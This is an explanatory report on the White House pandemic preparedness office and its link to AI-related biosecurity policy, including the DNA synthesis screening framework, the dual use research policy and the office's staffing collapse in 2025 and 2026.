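# The White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy and AI-related biosecurity

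## How Congress created the office and how it was launched, 2022 to 2023

The Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) is a small White House office that advises the President on pandemics and other biological threats and coordinates the federal agencies that deal with them. Congress created it in December 2022, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the Biden administration opened it in the summer of 2023. Most of its work concerned disease outbreaks. Its duties also include biosecurity, which means protecting people from the misuse of biology. This connected the office with AI policy after President Biden treated AI as a possible source of biological risk in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023.

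Earlier Presidents had appointed people to work on biodefense in the White House, but no law required them to, according to Sekar's Congressional Research Service report, *PREVENT Pandemics Act (P.L. 117-328, Division FF, Title II)* (2023). *The National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024), by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, describes how these posts came and went with successive crises. George W. Bush's administration created a special assistant for health and biodefense after the attacks of September 2001. Barack Obama's administration abolished that post after the H1N1 influenza pandemic, appointed a temporary coordinator for Ebola four years later, and then set up a biodefense directorate in the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates security policy. The first Trump administration eliminated the directorate and later had to appoint a temporary coordinator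 for COVID-19. The Biden administration restored the directorate in 2021. According to the commission, Congress acted after watching this on-and-off series of "temporarily appointed czars".

COVID-19 had also exposed failures that no single agency could fix. In a statement that Sekar quotes, the Senate health committee listed shortages of masks and ventilators, late or scarce tests, and public health data too old and inconsistent to give a full picture. Two agencies within the health department, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the emergency preparedness agency known as ASPR, had been unsure how to divide the work.

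Senators Patty Murray, a Democrat, and Richard Burr, a Republican, led that committee and began drafting a response in early 2021. They added the White House office only when they introduced the bill in March 2022. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) had asked for such an office, and its *Senate HELP Committee Announces PREVENT Pandemics Act Markup* credits the new provision to that recommendation. The committee approved the bill 20 to 2. In a floor speech late that year, which her office published as *Murray Calls for Congress to Pass Bipartisan PREVENT Pandemics Act*, Murray described the White House office as "mission control", a team in place around the clock to guide the federal response to new threats. Congress then included the bill in its year-end spending law, which took effect on 29 December 2022.

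### OPPR, the NSC and OSTP

When Congress created OPPR, others in the White House were already working on biology. The NSC kept its Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense, which remained separate from OPPR. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) handles science policy for the President. OSTP, not OPPR, later issued the main federal policies on DNA synthesis and risky research, including the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024).

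The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense criticized this arrangement, writing that OPPR and the NSC directorate "split responsibilities for biodefense, making implementation more difficult than Congress realized". It wanted the National Security Advisor to lead all biodefense work, with support from offices including OPPR and OSTP. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) repeats the criticism that a separate OPPR had divided pandemic preparedness from other biodefense work. The two assessments are not independent, since the commission is now based at the Atlantic Council. Still, the law does create an overlap, because it gives OPPR duties on "other biological threats" as well as pandemics, and the NSC already covered those threats.

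### DNA synthesis, dual use research and AI

Much of the policy OPPR became involved in concerns synthetic nucleic acids, which are DNA or RNA made to order from a written sequence. A laboratory sends the sequence to a company, which builds the molecule and ships it. Some laboratories make their own with a machine called a benchtop synthesizer. This is routine in modern biology, but someone might also use it to obtain parts of a dangerous virus without handling a natural sample. Scientists showed this was possible in 2002 by chemically synthesizing poliovirus, the event that opens *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

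Synthesis screening is the main safeguard. The seller checks that the customer is legitimate and compares the order with known sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA that screening rules link to dangerous pathogens or toxins. According to Epstein and colleagues, private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s for companies to use voluntarily. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body, has a common protocol for screening both sequences and customers. The health department has added its own recommendations, and ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* includes a guide to them for customers, sellers and manufacturers. When Congress created OPPR, no federal law required companies to screen.

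Dual use research is legitimate life sciences research whose results could also help someone cause serious harm. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense gives two well-known cases. In 2001 Australian researchers published a paper on modifying mousepox, a relative of smallpox, in a way that overcame vaccine protection in mice. In 2011 a virologist in the Netherlands presented his group's work making H5N1 bird flu more transmissible. Neither group meant harm. Such research is difficult to make policy for because the published method may be the dangerous part, and the commission found no consensus among scientists on which research is dangerous or how to oversee it.

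Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, was among the first to distinguish clearly between two ways AI could raise biological risk. First, chatbots built on large language models could make existing expertise available to more people. They combine knowledge from many sources, explain it at a beginner's level and point out things the user did not know to ask about. Sandbrink's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons and failed, by one hypothesis, partly because its lead scientist did not appreciate the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces. A chatbot might have corrected him. Second, biological design tools, which are AI systems trained on biological data such as protein sequences, help users design new proteins or other biological agents. These tools would mostly serve people who are already skilled,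 and Sandbrink feared they could increase the greatest harm such people could cause, even enabling them to create pathogens worse than any found in nature.

The evidence for either was thin in 2023, and Sandbrink called the risks "still largely speculative". In a one-hour exercise that Sandbrink cites, students without scientific training used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens and find companies that sold DNA without screening. No comparison group tried this with an ordinary search engine, so the exercise could not show how much the chatbots had added. Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people rarely write down, and nobody knew how far an AI assistant could replace it.

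Sandbrink's preferred remedy was to make screening of synthetic DNA orders mandatory. His reasoning explains why DNA synthesis became so prominent in AI policy. The output of a chatbot or design tool is only information until someone turns it into a molecule, so the DNA order is a natural place for a check. He also saw a weakness in screening, because design tools may produce a harmful protein whose genetic sequence resembles nothing on the screeners' lists, though it was unclear how often such a redesigned protein would still work.

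The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) reports a concern at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, that current screening could miss novel sequences designed with AI. It also notes that many of these designs may not be viable when made and tested. The number of AI-enabled biological tools has grown fast. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Most of these tools have ordinary uses, such as designing drugs and vaccines, which a pandemic office also has reason to want.

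### What the statute provides

Congress created OPPR in section 2104 of the PREVENT Pandemics Act, codified as *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*, 42 U.S.C. 300hh-3. The President appoints the director without Senate confirmation, although the same act required confirmation for the CDC director from January 2025. The statute sets no deadline for filling the OPPR post. The President may also appoint up to two associate directors. The director may hire up to 25 employees, engage consultants, and borrow staff from other agencies if those agencies' heads agree.

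The director is the President's principal advisor on pandemic preparedness and response and sits on the National Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council. The director also leads a working group that includes the White House budget office and the departments of health, homeland security and defense. The group meets regularly to evaluate "national biosecurity and pandemic preparedness issues" and makes recommendations to the agencies. During a response to a serious biological threat, the director must appoint an industry liaison within ten days.

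Congress also asked for documents on a schedule:

| Document | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness outlook: threats needing special attention over the next five years, and prospects for treatments and vaccines | Within the office's first year of operation, then a revision at least every five years | The President, and the public "to the extent practicable" |
| Preparedness report: current and emerging threats, agency roles, and gaps in federal policy | Within 18 months of 29 December 2022, then every two years | The President and two committees of Congress |

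The section does not mention AI, but two of the director's duties give the office a legal basis for working on it. One is to consult the budget director, the National Security Advisor, the head of OSTP and others on research and "emerging technologies that may advance the biosecurity and preparedness and response goals" of the government. The other is to look for opportunities to "leverage current and emerging technologies" against biological threats. Both duties concern the benefits of new technology, so to address AI as a danger the office had to rely on its broader mandate. That mandate covers any biological threat that may affect national security, which is broad enough to include a pathogen designed with AI, and requires the regular report to describe emerging threats.

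The director's powers are much narrower than the subjects the office covers. The director can advise, convene, recommend and oversee coordination. The strongest phrase in the statute allows the director to coordinate by "providing strategic direction" to the heads of agencies, but the section sets no penalty for an agency that ignores that direction. Agencies may give the director information but are not required to. The office cannot write regulations, inspect laboratories, fine companies or order DNA sellers to screen their customers.

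The office had no regulatory power, but it was part of the White House. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense counted 15 departments, 9 independent agencies and the Smithsonian Institution with some responsibility for biodefense, and observed that no department can tell another what to do, while the White House can. On that reasoning, the office might still settle disputes between agencies if the President backed it.

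The act authorized programs but appropriated no money, as Sekar pointed out, so the office depended on later spending bills. In July 2023 Murray, by then chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, said the Senate's draft bill would fully fund the office.

### The launch

The White House (2023) announced the office on 21 July 2023, about half a year after the act became law. KFF Health News' *White House Opens Permanent Pandemic Preparedness Office* (2023) noted that this was roughly two months after the COVID-19 public health emergency ended. OPPR took over the duties of the White House's COVID-19 and mpox teams, so it had existing outbreaks to manage from the start.

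The announcement made the office responsible for "leading, coordinating, and implementing" action on biological threats, which goes somewhat further than the advice and coordination described in the statute. The tasks it listed were the domestic response to diseases such as COVID-19, mpox, polio and influenza, the development and purchase of new vaccines and treatments, and the reports to Congress. The list did not include AI, DNA synthesis or dual-use research.

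Paul Friedrichs became the first director on 7 August 2023. He is a physician and retired Air Force major general, and a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail, *White House launches new pandemic office to be led by retired general* (2023), described him as a military combat surgeon. As Joint Staff Surgeon at the Pentagon, he had given medical advice to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Department's COVID-19 task force. He came to OPPR from the NSC, where he had run its side of the divided portfolio as senior director for global health security and biodefense.

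Nikki Romanik was his deputy director and chief of staff. She has a medical degree and had worked at the CDC for several years, including on its COVID-19 response. According to her curriculum vitae, she then spent part of 2022 at the World Health Organization and joined the White House mpox team that August.

Accounts of the office's size differ. Romanik, in a 2025 article for Think Global Health, wrote that the office had more than 20 experts, while NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* (2026) reports that staffing peaked at 15 employees in 2024. Borrowed staff and consultants may explain the difference.

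Most of what is on record about the office's work outside AI comes from people who worked there. Romanik credits it with leading the domestic responses to clade I mpox (one of the two main types of the virus), Marburg virus disease and bird flu. She says it also expanded and replenished the national stockpile of medical supplies, mapped all federal spending on vaccines, treatments and tests for biological threats, and set up the Bio-5 Alliance, a partnership with allied countries and industry to protect supplies of critical drugs. She made these claims in an article protesting the loss of the office's staff in 2025, so they are best read as a former leader's case for her own office. The 2023 announcement confirms that mpox, bird flu and medical supplies were among the office's assigned tasks, but not how well it handled them. Former officials who spoke to NOTUS anonymously said the office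 also spent much of its time on a less visible product, a playbook for responding to outbreaks.

At least one appointment to the office involved AI. Friedrichs invited David Relman, a professor and senior fellow at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, to contribute his expertise. The center's notice, *David Relman appointed to serve for the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*, lists bird flu and gaps in interagency policy among his topics, along with biosecurity for genomic data, "with a focus on the intersection of biology and artificial intelligence".

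## The AI order and the biosecurity policies of 2023 to 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, less than three months after OPPR's first director took office. Section 4.4 of the order concerns the risk that AI could help people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". The text in the Federal Register (2023) contains six main tasks. OSTP's director has a part in all of them, while OPPR's director appears in only two:

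| Task | Who leads | OSTP director's part | OPPR director's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate how AI could help people make such weapons | Department of Homeland Security | Advises | None |
| Commission a National Academies study on AI and biosecurity | Department of Defense | Advises, then receives the study | Receives the study |
| Write a framework for screening synthetic nucleic acids | OSTP | Leads | None |
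| Work with industry on technical standards for screening | NIST | Coordinates with NIST | None |
| Make the framework a condition of research funding | Agencies that fund life sciences research | Coordinates the review of funding terms with the National Security Advisor | None |
| Test how well screening works and report every year | Department of Homeland Security | Receives the report | Receives the report |

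In both cases OPPR was one of several recipients of a document that others would write. The order also listed the departments that OSTP had to consult on the screening framework. OPPR was not on that list, although OSTP could consult other agencies.

### The National Academies study

The Department of Defense sponsored the study, as Fuller reported in *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (2025). The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private nonprofit body that advises the government, released it in March 2025, two months after President Trump revoked the AI order.

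*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a National Academies report, assessed how much AI-enabled biological tools add to what people could do without them for three possible misuses. It found that the tools could already design and redesign toxins, but that the harm would probably stay local. Making an existing pathogen more virulent was harder. The tools might model particular features linked to virulence, but researchers had too little data to train them well, and virulence depends on complicated biological interactions. No available tool could design a new virus from scratch, and the report's committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so. The committee judged that this ability, if it emerged, would add most to the risk of a pandemic.

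AI helped mainly with ideas and designs. Someone would still have to build and test the organism, which the tools did not necessarily make easier, though better automated laboratories might. The committee therefore saw synthesis screening as an important checkpoint. It also warned that AI-designed toxins may get past screening, which supports the concern Sandbrink raised in 2023.

The committee's main proposal was an "if-then" strategy. AI models need large amounts of data, so new datasets can give early warning of new abilities. For example, if researchers learn which viral sequences are associated with greater virulence, then the government should test whether AI models can use that knowledge to design more virulent viruses. The committee wanted the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute, a NIST body that tested advanced AI models, to do this continuously.

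The committee also saw large benefits in AI and recommended using it to develop vaccines and treatments. It proposed a public-private partnership, similar to Operation Warp Speed for COVID-19 vaccines, that could give access to AI tools in an emergency. This was close to OPPR's field, but the committee addressed the proposal to the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and a health department agency that funds medical countermeasures. In its summary, the committee recommended no tasks for OPPR.

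These findings describe the tools of early 2025, and the committee expected them to change. The committee also concentrated on biological tools, so its study does little to settle how much general chatbots help. More evidence on chatbots has come since. According to the Congressional Research Service, the AI company Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had got around biosecurity safeguards in its models. Anthropic described these people as working scientists and did not assert that they meant harm.

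### The 2024 Framework

OSTP released the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 29 April 2024. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025) dates industry screening to 2009 and federal guidance to 2010. The health department's updated guidance (HHS 2023) was still voluntary, but OSTP's framework made similar practices a condition of federal research funding.

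The Framework applied to suppliers only indirectly. Anyone using federal life sciences funding would have to buy synthetic nucleic acids and benchtop synthesizers from companies that followed it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Each funding agency had to write this requirement into its own terms. The Department of Energy's *Financial Assistance Letter* (2025), for instance, gave guidance on applying the Framework to the department's life sciences awards.

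Executive Order 14110 gave agencies 180 days from the Framework's release, or until October 2024, to introduce the requirement. OSTP's September 2024 revision gave researchers and institutions a grace period until the following April (OSTP, 2024). *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gives the new start date as 26 April 2025.

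The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wrote a compliance guide for suppliers, *Providers* (2025), which takes most of its wording from the Framework. The guide describes the steps as follows.

The supplier first attests that it follows the Framework, either on a public website or in a statement to the customer and the funding agency. Someone authorized to answer for the supplier signs the attestation and updates it by 1 January each year. If the supplier stops complying, it has 72 hours to tell the federally funded customers and agencies that have its attestation.

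The supplier then screens each order by comparing every stretch of 200 nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA, with known sequences. If the closest match belongs to a federally regulated pathogen or toxin, that stretch is a sequence of concern, unless an unregulated organism has the identical sequence.

Dangerous bacteria have many genes that play no part in disease, such as the gene for DNA gyrase, an enzyme they need to copy their DNA. OSTP's September 2024 revision made clear that suppliers may exempt such genes from further checks on the customer. Suppliers may not exempt any sequence that comes from a regulated virus or that could make a weakened strain dangerous again.

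Suppliers check the identity of every customer. If a customer orders a sequence of concern that is not exempt, they must also verify that the customer belongs to a legitimate institution, has a legitimate need for the material and raises no red flags. They ask whether the customer will pass the DNA to anyone else and, if so, check the recipient too. They report suspicious orders to the authorities, usually the FBI, keep screening records for at least three years, and protect customer information and their databases of dangerous sequences.

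Benchtop synthesizers need different rules because users can make DNA without ordering it. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, manufacturers had to verify their customers and track legitimate use of the machines, including when a machine passed to a new user. They also had to limit sales of the machines' special chemicals to legitimate customers.

OSTP planned stricter screening from 13 October 2026. Suppliers would check stretches as short as 50 nucleotides and look for short pieces, ordered together or over time, that a customer could join into a sequence of concern. They would also try to screen for sequences known to cause disease or toxicity, even those from unregulated organisms. Screening would then have depended less on lists of organisms and more on what a sequence does.

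Suppose a researcher in a federally funded university laboratory needs a gene 1,000 nucleotides long. The researcher checks that the supplier has attested to the Framework, then places the order with a name, institution, address and contact details. The supplier's software checks all 801 overlapping stretches of 200 nucleotides in the gene. If the gene makes a fluorescent jellyfish protein, a common marker in cell biology, the software should find no sequence of concern, and the supplier ships the DNA. If it is an anthrax toxin gene, the supplier must confirm that the researcher works at the university and has a good reason to want it, such as vaccine research. If the supplier doubts the explanation, it can refuse the order and report it to the FBI. For the anthrax bacterium's DNA gyrase gene, the supplier may skip the extra checks.

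### Arguments about the Framework

Working through grants gives the government influence over suppliers, because few would want to lose federally funded customers. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) estimates that the federal government funds 75% of life sciences research. Agencies also already control the terms of their grants, so OSTP could act without waiting for Congress. It expected other research funders to adopt the same rules.

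The effect could also reach some private buyers. A draft CDC attestation form commits a company to screening its purchase orders, with no exception for customers without federal grants, so a company that kept this commitment would screen every customer's orders.

The Framework's weakness was that privately funded buyers could still use a supplier that did no screening, and a person planning an attack is unlikely to be using federal funds. The Johns Hopkins center supported the Framework but wanted Congress to extend it to all buyers. In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also urged OSTP to work with Congress on rules that cover more than federally funded research. Some AI company leaders agree. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, signed the Foundation for American Innovation's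 *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, an open letter asking Congress for a national requirement.

Critics also objected that suppliers vouched for their own compliance. The CDC estimated that its draft form would take 20 minutes to complete. The supplier Molecular Assemblies attested in three sentences in its *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*. Such statements hold a company to a promise, but they cannot show whether its software catches dangerous orders. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) called the Framework and the 2024 dual use policy inadequate because they "rely on self-reporting". ARI recommended audits and stress tests.

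Executive Order 14110 had directed the Department of Homeland Security to stress-test suppliers' screening and send the results each year to the National Security Advisor, OSTP and OPPR. President Trump revoked the order, and with it this instruction, in January 2025, three months before the purchasing rule was due to start. Receiving those results was the only role the order gave OPPR in the Framework, and OSTP's announcement of the Framework does not mention OPPR.

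### The 2024 dual use policy

On 6 May 2024, a week after the Framework, OSTP issued its policy on dangerous biological research, the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024). According to the policy's text, OSTP acted under the 2022 National Biodefense Strategy and another section of the spending law that had created OPPR. The policy did not come from the AI order. It replaced three earlier policies, from 2012, 2014 and 2017, with a single system for federally funded research. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) called it a major step forward and noted that it followed more than two years of dialogue.

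The policy divides the research it covers into two categories. If a project fits both, Category 2 applies:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogens and toxins | Federally regulated agents and toxins, and most other pathogens in the two highest risk groups | Pathogens likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause moderate to severe disease, including any that an experiment might make so |
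| Results that bring research under the policy | Any of nine, including greater virulence, resistance to treatment and a wider range of hosts | Greater transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion in humans, or the use or re-creation of an extinct pandemic pathogen |
| Who reviews it | The research institution and the funding agency | The research institution, the funding agency and the department above it |
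| Progress reports | Yearly | Every six months |

A project must also pose a serious enough risk. For Category 1, someone must be able to misuse the results, with little or no modification, to cause significant harm. For Category 2, the research must be likely to involve an enhanced or extinct pathogen that could seriously threaten public health, health systems or national security. Routine disease surveillance and vaccine production typically fall outside Category 2.

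The scientist first decides whether a proposal might fall into either category and tells the funding agency when applying. The agency then judges the proposal's scientific merit and, if it is considering funding the work, notifies the scientist's institution. A committee of at least five people there checks the scientist's assessment, weighs risks and benefits, and drafts a plan to reduce the risks.

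The funding agency then reviews the committee's work. For Category 2 research, it sends the proposal to its parent department, where a panel with expertise in areas such as biosafety, national security and ethics must consider whether a safer method could answer the same question equally well. In either category, the experiments cannot begin until the funding agency decides that the benefits justify the risks and approves the safety plan. If a project unexpectedly moves into one of the categories later, the scientist must stop and seek review. Breaking the rules could cost an institution federal funding for its other life sciences research as well.

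The Trump administration's complaint about self-reporting is partly fair, since scientists and institutions were responsible for recognizing which of their projects the policy covered. But agencies could ask for more information about any proposal, and once they knew a project was covered, the scientist could not approve it alone.

Agencies were also supposed to send yearly reports on their funding decisions, risk assessments and safety measures to the National Security Advisor and the directors of OSTP and OPPR. These reports would have informed OPPR about the government's riskiest biological research but given it no authority over that research. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace it (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

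### In silico research and the October 2024 memorandum

Purely computational, or in silico, research fell outside both categories. OSTP encouraged institutions to oversee it voluntarily, regardless of who funded it, if it could produce a model that directly helps someone design an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a new biological agent or toxin. No federal agency had to approve the work. The institution would weigh the benefits and risks, decide whether the research should go ahead, and consider how to share the results and data responsibly.

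President Biden returned to this gap in a national security memorandum on AI issued on 24 October 2024 (White House, 2024). It gave OSTP, NSC staff and OPPR 540 days to write guidance on the benefits and risks of in silico biological and chemical research, drawing on the dual use policy. It did not say which of the three would lead. The task went further than anything in section 4.4 of Executive Order 14110 because OPPR would help write the guidance instead of receiving someone else's report.

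The deadline was 17 April 2026. The three offices do not appear to have published any such guidance. OPPR could not have helped, because it had been empty since mid-2025, according to NOTUS.

The memorandum gave its more technical biosecurity work to other agencies, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024). The AI Safety Institute was to seek voluntary tests of at least two leading AI models before their release, including tests of whether they could speed up the development of biological weapons. The Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security and the institute were to plan classified tests. The National Science Foundation was to bring universities and scientific publishers together to agree on voluntary standards for publishing biological models and data. The foundation's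 work overlapped with the guidance OPPR was supposed to help write, but was due almost a year before it.

### What former officials say about OPPR's role

Several former officials told NOTUS in 2026 that OPPR had played an important part in completing policy on biological threats under President Biden. Their claim appears alongside a discussion of gain-of-function research, so they may have meant the dual use policy. The article does not identify a particular policy or describe what OPPR's staff did.

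The claim is plausible because every affected department had to agree to the dual use policy, and Congress had created OPPR partly to coordinate departments on such matters. Such coordination is often not mentioned in the final document. However, OSTP and NSC staff could also have done it, and no published record confirms the former officials' account. The policy lists OSTP as the issuing office and OPPR's director only as a recipient of reports.

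## The office under the second Trump administration, 2025 to 2026

In an April 2024 interview with TIME, Donald Trump called OPPR a "way of giving out pork" and said he would probably disband it because the country had learned a lot and could mobilize. Abolishing the office would require Congress, but as president he could leave it without staff or money.

OPPR was easy to empty because it had few staff and little money of its own. According to Goodman's March 2025 CNN report, *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness*, its staff came on loan from other agencies, which kept paying their salaries. Congress eventually added money to the Executive Office of the President's budget but did not reserve any of it for OPPR. Friedrichs, the office's first director, estimated that the office would need about $6.8 million to carry out all its assigned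 functions. A Biden administration official told TIME that the office had cost about $2 million to run in 2024.

### The departures of 2025

TIME reported in January 2025 that more than half of the staff were due to leave by Inauguration Day, 20 January. Friedrichs and his deputy, Nikki Romanik, were political appointees and left with President Biden. Several career officials went back to their home agencies. Writing for Think Global Health, Romanik says the Trump administration inherited six staff members. Goodman wrote in March that only one would remain after that week, and that it was unclear who this person reported to. The White House had also taken OPPR's pages off its website. Romanik says all the staff had left by the end of June 2025.

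The office's routine work shrank too. After bird flu appeared in dairy cattle in March 2024, Friedrichs held daily calls with the agencies involved, and by the end of the Biden administration the calls were weekly. A source told Goodman that some meetings continued about twice a month under Trump, though it was unclear which agencies took part.

### Gerald Parker

In February 2025 several news outlets reported that Trump had chosen Gerald Parker to lead OPPR. CBS News' *Trump taps Gerald Parker to be new head of pandemic office* (2025) relied on two unnamed US officials, while other reports, including CIDRAP's *Trump names One Health expert to lead pandemic response office*, relied on earlier coverage. Parker is a veterinarian who once commanded the Army's infectious disease research institute. He had also chaired the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which had drafted recommendations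 on research that could create riskier pathogens. Ashish Jha, who had coordinated Biden's COVID-19 response, called him "a very good choice".

Parker never became OPPR's director. Romanik writes that Parker was senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response at the NSC, and Goodman gave him the same title while he still held it. Officials confirmed this for STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns, officials say* (2025). They also said that the White House had never corrected the earlier reports, according to passages that the blogger hogvet51 reproduced in *Federal Infrastructure Devoid of Pandemic Preparedness*. NOTUS still described Parker as OPPR's appointed leader in July 2026. The mistake was easy to make because he took over some of OPPR's work as the office shrank.

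He resigned in July 2025 after about six months. The officials who spoke to STAT said he had spent months trying to build up his NSC directorate but could not bring in more people. Romanik describes the directorate as empty after the resignation, while STAT counted one part-time employee.

### Sara Brenner and Rachel Idowu

OPPR then had no staff for about a year. During that time, the United States had a record measles outbreak, hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship, and Ebola spread in the Democratic Republic of Congo. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, still listed the director's post as vacant on 9 June 2026.

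In early July the White House brought in Sara Brenner, on loan from the health department, to lead the office. A spokesperson told NOTUS that she would help with "the multiple ongoing outbreaks". Brenner is a physician who had been second in command at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before becoming a senior counselor to Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. She had also been a senior policy adviser on biomedical science and technology at OSTP, according to ABC News' *What to know about acting FDA Commissioner Dr. Sara Brenner* (2026). NOTUS reported that she had not spoken publicly about gain-of-function research.

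Rachel Idowu, a CDC epidemiologist who worked on the 2014 Ebola outbreak, returned to the NSC as its director of bioresponse at about the same time. Former officials told NOTUS that both women were experienced and capable, but they doubted that two people could do the job. One said that nobody could run OPPR "as an army of one".

On 30 November 2026 Kennedy announced that Brenner would become acting head of the FDA. He posted that she "will soon take over" (quoted in Inquisitr's *Sara Brenner to replace Kyle Diamantas as acting FDA commissioner*, 2026), so she had not yet started.

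It is unclear who leads OPPR now. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* listed Brenner as OPPR's director on 10 November, before the FDA announcement. Neither ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026) nor CIDRAP's *Kennedy appoints ‘MAHA mom’ to top FDA post* mentions OPPR or a successor there. Brenner may keep both jobs for a time, or OPPR may again have no leader. An acting FDA commissioner can typically serve for 210 days.

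### How many people worked there

Published figures for OPPR's size under Biden range from 15 to more than 20:

| Staff | Source | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | NOTUS | Employees at the office's peak in 2024 |
| 18 | TIME | Staff in January 2025, including 14 career officials on temporary assignment |
| About 20 | Goodman | Staff the office "once" had |
| More than 20 | Romanik, in Think Global Health | "Experts" on the team under Biden |

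TIME's figure is the most useful for the handover, because it comes from that month and shows how many people were there temporarily.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), a Washington Post report, refers to a team of as many as 30 people, which included everyone in the White House who worked on biological security, not just OPPR staff. SEJ's news digest *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026) lists two OPPR employees in 2026, apparently including Idowu, who works for the NSC. NOTUS reported that OPPR had only Brenner.

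### Whether the vacancy broke the law

Under the statute, OPPR "shall be headed by a Director" whom the President appoints. The statute sets no deadline for the appointment, but leaving the post empty for well over a year is hard to reconcile with that wording. The rule on staff is looser, since the U.S. Code caps the number of staff but sets no minimum.

Brenner may not have been formally appointed director. The White House told NOTUS that she was "on detail" to lead the office and did not say whether Trump had appointed her. Under the statute, the director can borrow staff from other agencies, but the director is a presidential appointee with a salary set by law.

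The office's first report to Congress was due by 29 June 2024, under Friedrichs. It is unclear whether his team delivered it, and Romanik does not mention it among the office's achievements. The second report was due by 29 June 2026, when the office had nobody to write it.

Lawrence Gostin, a professor of health law at Georgetown University, told Goodman that a President cannot dismantle an agency that Congress set up. Senator Patty Murray, who co-wrote the law, agreed that Trump could not legally disband OPPR. She objected that he had moved it into the NSC, although the law makes it a separate office. Trump's order of 20 January 2025 on the structure of the NSC gave OPPR's director a seat on the council, so the post still formally existed.

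Murray's objection does not appear to have led to formal action. Romanik, Goodman and NOTUS mention no lawsuit over the vacancy or vote in Congress to end it. Congress often uses spending to influence the executive branch, but it had never set aside money specifically for OPPR.

Moving the work to the NSC also made it harder for outsiders to follow. The public can request OPPR's records, Goodman explained, while a different law protects the NSC's records from disclosure. On 16 July 2026, shortly after Brenner's appointment, the watchdog group American Oversight (2026) sent records requests to OPPR and the health department. It asked for:

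- current pandemic plans and the playbook for responding to biological incidents
- records of meetings and briefings that OPPR had convened with other agencies
- Brenner's messages about emerging diseases
- ethics and personnel records on her appointment
- her communications with the White House as Kennedy's counselor

The personnel records could show whether Trump formally made her director. None of the requests specifically concerns AI, DNA synthesis or dual use research.

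### The dispute over the new arrangement

Critics say the government lost knowledge that it cannot quickly replace. Romanik argues that OPPR's staff knew how the agencies worked and whom to call, and that without them the White House would be "rebuilding from scratch" in the next crisis. Friedrichs told Goodman that he never had a chance to hand over the office's work to Parker. The staff did pass their outbreak playbook to the NSC as the office closed. One former official told NOTUS that the administration had probably consulted the playbook, but the official did not know how closely the administration was following it.

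They also say agencies need someone above them to settle disputes. Another former official told NOTUS that agencies sometimes struggle to coordinate alone, so "somebody needs to break the tie". Congress created OPPR partly for this reason.

Many of these critics worked for OPPR or elsewhere in Biden's White House and have reason to defend what they built. But three of the four former officials who described the cuts to the Washington Post had also worked for Trump.

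The White House disputes that it has neglected the office's work. In July 2025 it told STAT that biosecurity and pandemic response had moved to the Homeland Security Council, another White House body. A year later it told NOTUS that the National Security Council, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council were handling pandemic preparedness jointly with the agencies. It argued that this arrangement covered global and domestic needs.

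Some outside experts see merit in bringing the work together. Raj Panjabi, who ran the NSC's biodefense directorate under Biden, told Goodman in March 2025 that the NSC's strong policy process makes it easier to get things done. He thought it was good to have one person in charge in one office. The Atlantic Council cautioned against assuming that a reorganization means weaker preparedness, but concluded that staff cuts had left the White House with too few people working on biological threats.

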